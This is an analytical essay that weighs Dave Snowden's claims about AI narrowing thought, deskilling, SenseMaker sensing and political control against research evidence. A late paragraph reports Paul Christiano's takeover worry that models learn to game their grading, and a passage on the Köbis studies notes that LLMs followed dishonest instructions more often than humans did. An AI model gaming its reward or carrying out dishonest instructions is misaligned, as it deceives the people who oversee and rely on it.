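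Prompting can also restore much of the variety. When Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) had GPT-4 invent products for students, its ideas were more alike than those of student groups. They then told it to draft a list, revise the ideas to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then describe them. Average similarity fell to 0.255, compared with 0.243 for the student groups. Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler prompt, asking for several answers and the probability of each. In creative writing, this raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. They attribute part of the original problem to human raters, who prefer familiar text and so train models to produce it.

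Perkin advises pushing models past the average with metaphors, assigned roles and ideas from other fields, and these results suggest that similar prompts can work. They also show that "by design" is too strong, since the variety is still in the model. But most people will not write such prompts, so narrowing is a fair description of ordinary use. The experiments measured metaphors, toys and product ideas, and did not test whether a management team that uses an LLM considers fewer explanations of its own problems.

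### Snowden's remedy

Snowden wants organisations to design their training data, and the method he has in mind is SenseMaker. He told Dawson that his company originally developed it, partly through work for the American defence research agency DARPA, to create "epistemically balanced training datasets". *Fragile foundations* (2025), a report on generative AI by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, similarly recommends avoiding "training data monocultures".

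The process starts with many short stories about everyday experience, such as nurses' accounts of something that happened on a shift. Each nurse then interprets her own story, often by placing a dot inside a triangle. If the corners stand for rules, colleagues and personal judgement, a dot near the rules corner might be recorded as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The software can then compare thousands of stories by their tellers' interpretations, without an analyst or algorithm having to decide what the nurses meant. Snowden did not explain to Dawson what makes such a dataset balanced, but presumably it includes enough kinds of people that no one group's view dominates. Somebody still has to choose whom to ask and what the corners stand for, and a nurse who acted as she did because she was exhausted could not record that reason in this triangle.

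Snowden would then collect small-scale examples from history, such as the events before past terrorist attacks or how people found new solutions to poverty. When current stories begin to form a similar pattern, the system would send an "anticipatory trigger", which alerts people to look. On HappySignals he applies the idea to business, where the alerts would warn executives of a possible shift sooner than conventional scanning would, though they would not predict its timing. He did not tell Dawson what kind of program would match the patterns. A few thousand stories are far too few to train an LLM from scratch. They could be added to an existing one, but its output would still be influenced by its web training, so a smaller program for comparing patterns seems a better fit.

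Snowden criticises scenario planning because it relies on historical data, and The Cynefin Company's *Needles in Haystacks* warns that "hindsight will not result in foresight of itself". An alert built from past cases seems open to the same objection. Snowden would probably answer that the alert only directs human attention. The system doesn't identify what is happening or recommend a response, and the people who investigate can form a hypothesis that fits no earlier case.

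This answers the objection only for false alerts, which take up some time but may teach people something. A danger unlike anything in the collection will not set off an alert, and people who have come to trust the system may be slower to notice it. The same defence also covers some uses of LLMs, though Snowden might not like that. A manager who asks an LLM what she may have overlooked, and then investigates for herself, is using it only to direct her attention.

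Getting someone's attention also does not guarantee a response. Cognitive Edge's *Spotting anomalies* concedes that people who receive a warning may lack the resources or political support to act on it, and that executives tend to judge a situation by what they have already decided to do.

Snowden has a commercial interest in the subject. The Cynefin Company sells SenseMaker licences and training, and its *QuickSense perspectives on AI* advertises a ready-made survey of attitudes to AI with optional consulting. The evidence the company offers comes largely from clients and partners. Its *Managing complex systems* describes a programme with the United Nations Development Programme that began in 2015, and Snowden's slides quote someone at the Royal College of Nursing who no longer feels she speaks on the nurses' behalf, because "their voices are in the room with me". Snowden also co-wrote a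 2019 journal article on SenseMaker as a research tool.

University researchers have also used the software. In 2017 a team including Sabine Lee and Susan Bartels gathered about 2,500 stories in Haiti about the lives of women and girls near United Nations bases, and 265 of them featured children whose fathers were peacekeepers. The team's prompts had not asked about such children, so open-ended stories can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for. The stories could not show how common the problem was, because the storytellers were not a representative sample. The study also did not test the triggers, and Snowden gave Dawson no figures for how often they had caught something real or raised a false alarm. A buyer would need both figures. If 10 stories in 10,000 are early signs of trouble, a system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will send about 509 alerts, of which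 nine are real.

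## Over-reliance in organisations and government

Snowden wants software to point people towards a problem and leave them to work out what is going on, which only works if people can still do that. His main warning about AI is that people will come to depend on it and lose the abilities they stop using.

### What he thinks people will lose

His favourite example is that he can smell snow coming and his children can't. In a post for The Cynefin Company, he adds that Indigenous friends in Australia worry because they can no longer smell the seasons changing. He doesn't blame AI in either case, and the cases differ. His children probably never learned to smell snow, whereas his friends had an ability and noticed that it was failing them. (The seasons may also have changed, in which case there is nothing wrong with anyone's nose.)

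The same difference exists at work. A lawyer with twenty years' experience who has an LLM review contracts may get rusty, but she knows what a good review looks like and could probably regain her skill with practice. A trainee who has always used an LLM never developed that skill. Snowden seems more worried about the trainee. On OrgDev with Distinction he suggested that people must do some routine work for five years before they can do work that takes insight, and he praised the days when managers learned as apprentices. He gave no source for the five-year figure, which must vary a great deal between jobs.

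He has also raised the possibility of a much slower loss. On Amplifying Cognition, he complained that Australia's emphasis on science and engineering in schools could destroy innovation, and added, "In epigenetics terms, after three generations, you can lose capability." The remark was about schools, not AI, and although it sounds like a biological basis for his fears about dependence, the biology does not support it.

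Epigenetic marks are chemical tags on DNA and the proteins that package it. They make genes more or less active without changing the DNA sequence. Some plants and worms pass such marks on for several generations. Mammals erase most of theirs twice, in the early embryo and again in the cells that become eggs and sperm, and the evidence that people inherit them across three generations is weak. Most of that evidence concerns famine and other physical stress. People who were in the womb during the Dutch famine of 1944–45 still had altered marks on a growth gene six decades later, but the famine had affected them directly. Nobody has shown that when people stop practising a skill, their grandchildren are born less able to learn it.

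A family can still lose a skill in three generations, because children learn from adults. Languages often disappear this way. Snowden told OrgDev with Distinction that his grandmother's school hung a wooden badge round her neck for speaking Welsh, and a child punished this way may not speak Welsh to her own children. But this loss is cultural, and their descendants can reverse it by taking lessons.

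### Evidence on lost skills

*Is AI making us stupid?*, a short research review by Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), distinguishes skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic abilities, such as attention and working memory. People acquire and keep skills by practising, so they will almost certainly lose some skill if they hand all the practice to AI. Basic abilities are much harder to change. People who do brain training get better at the exercises and at little else, so Cash and colleagues expect these abilities to be fairly resistant to AI too. They leave open whether years of reliance, especially in childhood, could have a larger effect. If people evolved to reason abductively, as Snowden believes, that ability may be safer than he fears. The skills and knowledge people need to form good hunches are more at risk.

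A school experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, described in the review, shows how this can happen. Nearly a thousand Turkish students practised new mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot helped students solve more practice problems, but when tested without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. Those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those who had practised without AI. This failure to learn is what Snowden worries about in trainees, and the tutoring version largely prevented it.

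The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from Polish hospitals. Endoscopists there use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists carried out without AI, before and after their centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

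That is a worrying result, but the researchers did not assign doctors to work with or without AI, so the season or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop. The doctors may also have been busier, since the study covered 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The study also does not show a lasting loss. The doctors were still using AI in other examinations, so they may have become less watchful while keeping their skill. To find out, researchers would have to take the AI away for good and see whether detection recovered.

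The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. The trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* also describes the evidence on long-term effects as scarce. But in a study of six endoscopists, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. AI that marks growths may teach beginners what to look for. With so few participants, though, the endoscopists who trained with AI may simply have been better to begin with.

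*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, attracted far more publicity. The researchers had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essays, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. This is an effect during use, and it is unsurprising because people rarely memorise sentences they did not compose.

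The evidence for a more lasting effect comes from a fourth session, to which only 18 people returned. Nine of them had used ChatGPT before and now wrote without it. Their brain connectivity was weaker than the unaided group's had become with practice. This may only reflect a lack of practice, since the nine were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, and weaker connectivity does not necessarily mean worse writing. Many newspapers nevertheless reported the result as harm to the brain.

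### Judgement and honesty

On HappySignals, Snowden makes the stronger claim that there is now "strong evidence" that people who use AI lose the capacity for judgement, "particularly moral judgment". The most relevant research is a set of 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published in Nature in September 2025.

In the main task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. When they reported the result themselves, about 95% were honest. When they wrote rules for a machine to report it, about 75% were honest. In another version, they only set a dial between accuracy and profit, and honesty fell to between 12% and 16%. People seem to find it easier to cheat when they can ask a machine for profit without telling it to lie. LLMs also carried out openly dishonest instructions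 much more often than human assistants did.

An employer who gives staff an AI agent and a sales target should take this seriously. But the experiments show what people do while they delegate, and Köbis and colleagues did not test whether anyone was less honest afterwards. The participants presumably still knew that lying was wrong. If so, the remedy would be to make people give explicit instructions or do the reporting themselves. Something closer to retraining would be needed if they had lost moral judgement.

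In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues came closer to testing moral judgement. They showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and the advice changed many answers, even among people who knew it came from a chatbot. Most participants thought they would have answered the same way without it. So AI can influence a moral judgement without the user realising, but this too is an effect during use. Snowden has not given a source for his "strong evidence" of lost capacity, and none appears to exist.

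### The gorilla and the value of many observers

Snowden doesn't think people were good at noticing things before AI. He often tells the story of 24 radiologists, 20 of whom missed a gorilla in a lung scan. His slides accurately report the original experiment, by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013), but he tends to change it when he tells it aloud. On OrgDev with Distinction, he said the radiologists were looking for anomalies. That makes their failure sound worse than it was, since they had only been asked to report nodules.

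He also said that the 17% who see the gorilla come to believe they were wrong once they talk to the others. The experiment included no such conversation, so this is his addition, though it is plausible because people often give way to a majority. The 17% was four people out of 24. With so few, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 5% to 37%, so a manager can't assume that 17% of the staff have seen what everyone else has missed.

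The effect of expertise on this kind of blindness is also unclear. None of the 25 untrained people in the 2013 study saw the gorilla, so the radiologists did slightly better. But in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large one. They regard this as a sign of expertise, because experts filter out what is irrelevant to the task. Snowden agrees that this filtering is useful, since scans almost never contain gorillas. It can also make experts miss things that matter, though, and some of the studies in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* tested whether radiologists would miss a large breast mass while looking for something else.

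Snowden's answer is to ask many people. Some arithmetic, which is not his, shows why this could work. If n people look independently and each has a chance p of noticing something, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For ten people with a 17% chance each, that is 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%. But if all ten rely on the same LLM summary of the scans, and the summary includes the gorilla only 17% of the time, the group's chance stays near 17%, however many people read it. Most teams would fall in between, because people who read the same summary also see things for themselves.

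This is the strongest reason to worry about a whole organisation using the same model, even if nobody in it loses any skill. It also explains why Snowden wants people to interpret things before they talk to each other. But if each of the ten also had a 5% chance of reporting something that wasn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%, and somebody would have to decide which reports to believe.

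### What he would have organisations do

Snowden told Dawson on Amplifying Cognition that his company was testing whether employees could tell real data from AI-made data. He imagined a rolling programme in which people repeatedly discover that they have mistaken a fake person for a real one, or a real person for a fake. He thinks people learn most from anomalies, so each mistake would make them more alert. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them.

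A falling score would be hard to interpret, because the models keep getting better at imitation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted with both a person and GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a character, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Most jobs also don't require people to tell real from fake. An accountant who can see that a report's figures are wrong doesn't need to know whether a person or a program wrote it. Employers could test staff more directly by planting errors in AI-made work and counting how many they catch.

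Snowden would also track what employees think about AI, because attitudes change before behaviour does, while compliance figures show a problem only after it has happened. For example, a team might call checking the model's work a waste of time months before an unchecked mistake reaches a customer. The idea is reasonable, but he gave Dawson no evidence that attitudes had predicted such mistakes.

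His most ambitious proposal is to turn the whole workforce into a human sensor network. Managers describe a situation to everyone, and each person interprets it alone, in about three minutes. Software then shows the managers which views are common and which are rare, so they can talk to the few who saw something different. In *Dave Snowden*, an episode of the podcast What Can We Do In These Powerful Times?, he said executives can have the results within half an hour. A newer method, Swarm Compass, repeats the process over a day until the organisation knows what most people agree on and who the outliers are.

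On HappySignals he gives three conditions for a crowd to be wise. Its members must know the field, must not talk to one another or see one another's guesses, and must have no personal stake in the result. Employees judging a planned reorganisation do not meet the third condition, because their jobs may depend on the answer. Repeated rounds could break the second if people learn what others said, so the first round is probably the best place to look for outliers. Employees could also paste the question into a chatbot, and many answers from the same model would look like a consensus among employees.

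SenseMaker also lets people report small concerns they would normally keep to themselves, such as an engineer's feeling that something is wrong. The software removes their identity and almost all of what they wrote, then alerts the organisation when similar reports accumulate. This protects people who fear retaliation, and Snowden is right that whistleblowers often suffer for speaking up. But a single serious incident may never produce enough reports to trigger an alert, so the system cannot replace an ordinary complaints procedure.

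Organisations can accept this critique and still use AI. In a March 2026 newsletter, which Snowden did not sign, The Cynefin Company gives machines most of the work in clear situations and has them support experts in complicated ones. In complex situations, machines may look for patterns after people have run experiments, and in chaotic ones people must act first. The last rule is too strict, since automatic systems shut down reactors and halt stock trading faster than people could. But those systems follow rules that people wrote in advance, which may not fit an unfamiliar crisis.

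Snowden was blunter on OrgDev with Distinction, where he said that AI is better than the big consultancies at recycling old documents for new clients, and that anyone whom AI has made more productive was probably doing a bad job before. Simon Wardley, his partner in "An AI Rant", also accepts that AI has uses. Gurteen Knowledge Blog's *Using generative AI with care* (2026) describes a post by Wardley as a set of warnings about generative AI, not an argument against using it. The Lounge announced that the two men would disagree about some things but did not specify which.

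### Elections, billionaires and AI takeover

Snowden fears that AI will help a few people control what everyone else believes. He told Dawson on Amplifying Cognition that bots already send each voter a tailored lie on social media as an election approaches. He compared this to Neal Stephenson's novel *Fall; or, Dodge in Hell*, in which only the rich can afford to have someone select reliable information for them.

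Tailoring may be the least important part of how LLMs persuade people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in Science in December 2025 that conversations with LLMs changed political opinions in an experiment with nearly 77,000 British adults, but that adapting the arguments to each person added little. The models were more persuasive when their developers had trained them to persuade and when they made more factual claims, and these changes also tended to make them less accurate. So Snowden is right to worry about falsehoods, but a campaign may not need to know much about each voter to spread them.

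He also told Dawson that super-rich people from one narrow culture were "determining the world", and that he did not expect politicians to bring AI under control. He then said that autistic people were running things. He offered no evidence for this generalisation, and his argument does not need it, because a few companies do control the leading models, whatever their owners' personalities. His ranking of the dangers is unclear. He calls dependence the main one, but minutes later says that political control worries him most.

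Snowden would worry less about AI if it were going to be intelligent. He told Bent that the danger is that people are meeting it halfway by letting machines curate their lives, "not that it will exceed us in intelligence".

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, fears almost the opposite. According to *'Sock puppets'*, a November 2026 article in Forbes Australia, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". On the podcast Bankless in 2023, he had put the chance of a takeover at roughly 10–20%. He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. To be dangerous in this way, a model only needs to be good at getting what its training rewarded. A "super-fast set of algorithms" might be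 good at that without understanding anything in the way Snowden thinks people do. Snowden's point about dependence makes Christiano's worry more serious, since people who can no longer do a job will find it harder to take it back from an AI that does it badly or dishonestly.

Snowden has little advice for governments on LLMs. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and he thinks software engineers should have compulsory ethics training. But in his main interviews he does not say who should test new models, what the law should forbid or who should pay when an AI causes harm. The European field guide he led is about crises in general and came out before ChatGPT.

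Snowden has much more to say about how governments could listen to citizens. He told Bent that his "big idea" is for 17-year-olds in every school in the world to collect stories from the people around them, so that officials can see what people in each district think. His company has tried this in Wales, Sweden, Colombia and Australia, and he was looking for money to expand it. He believes it would also help with fake news, because it is easier to know where a story came from than to check whether it is true. But a story collected by a real teenager can still be false, and a government could use the stories to find its critics. Snowden would let people keep a story private and share only their interpretation of it, though in a small village that may not be enough to hide who they are.
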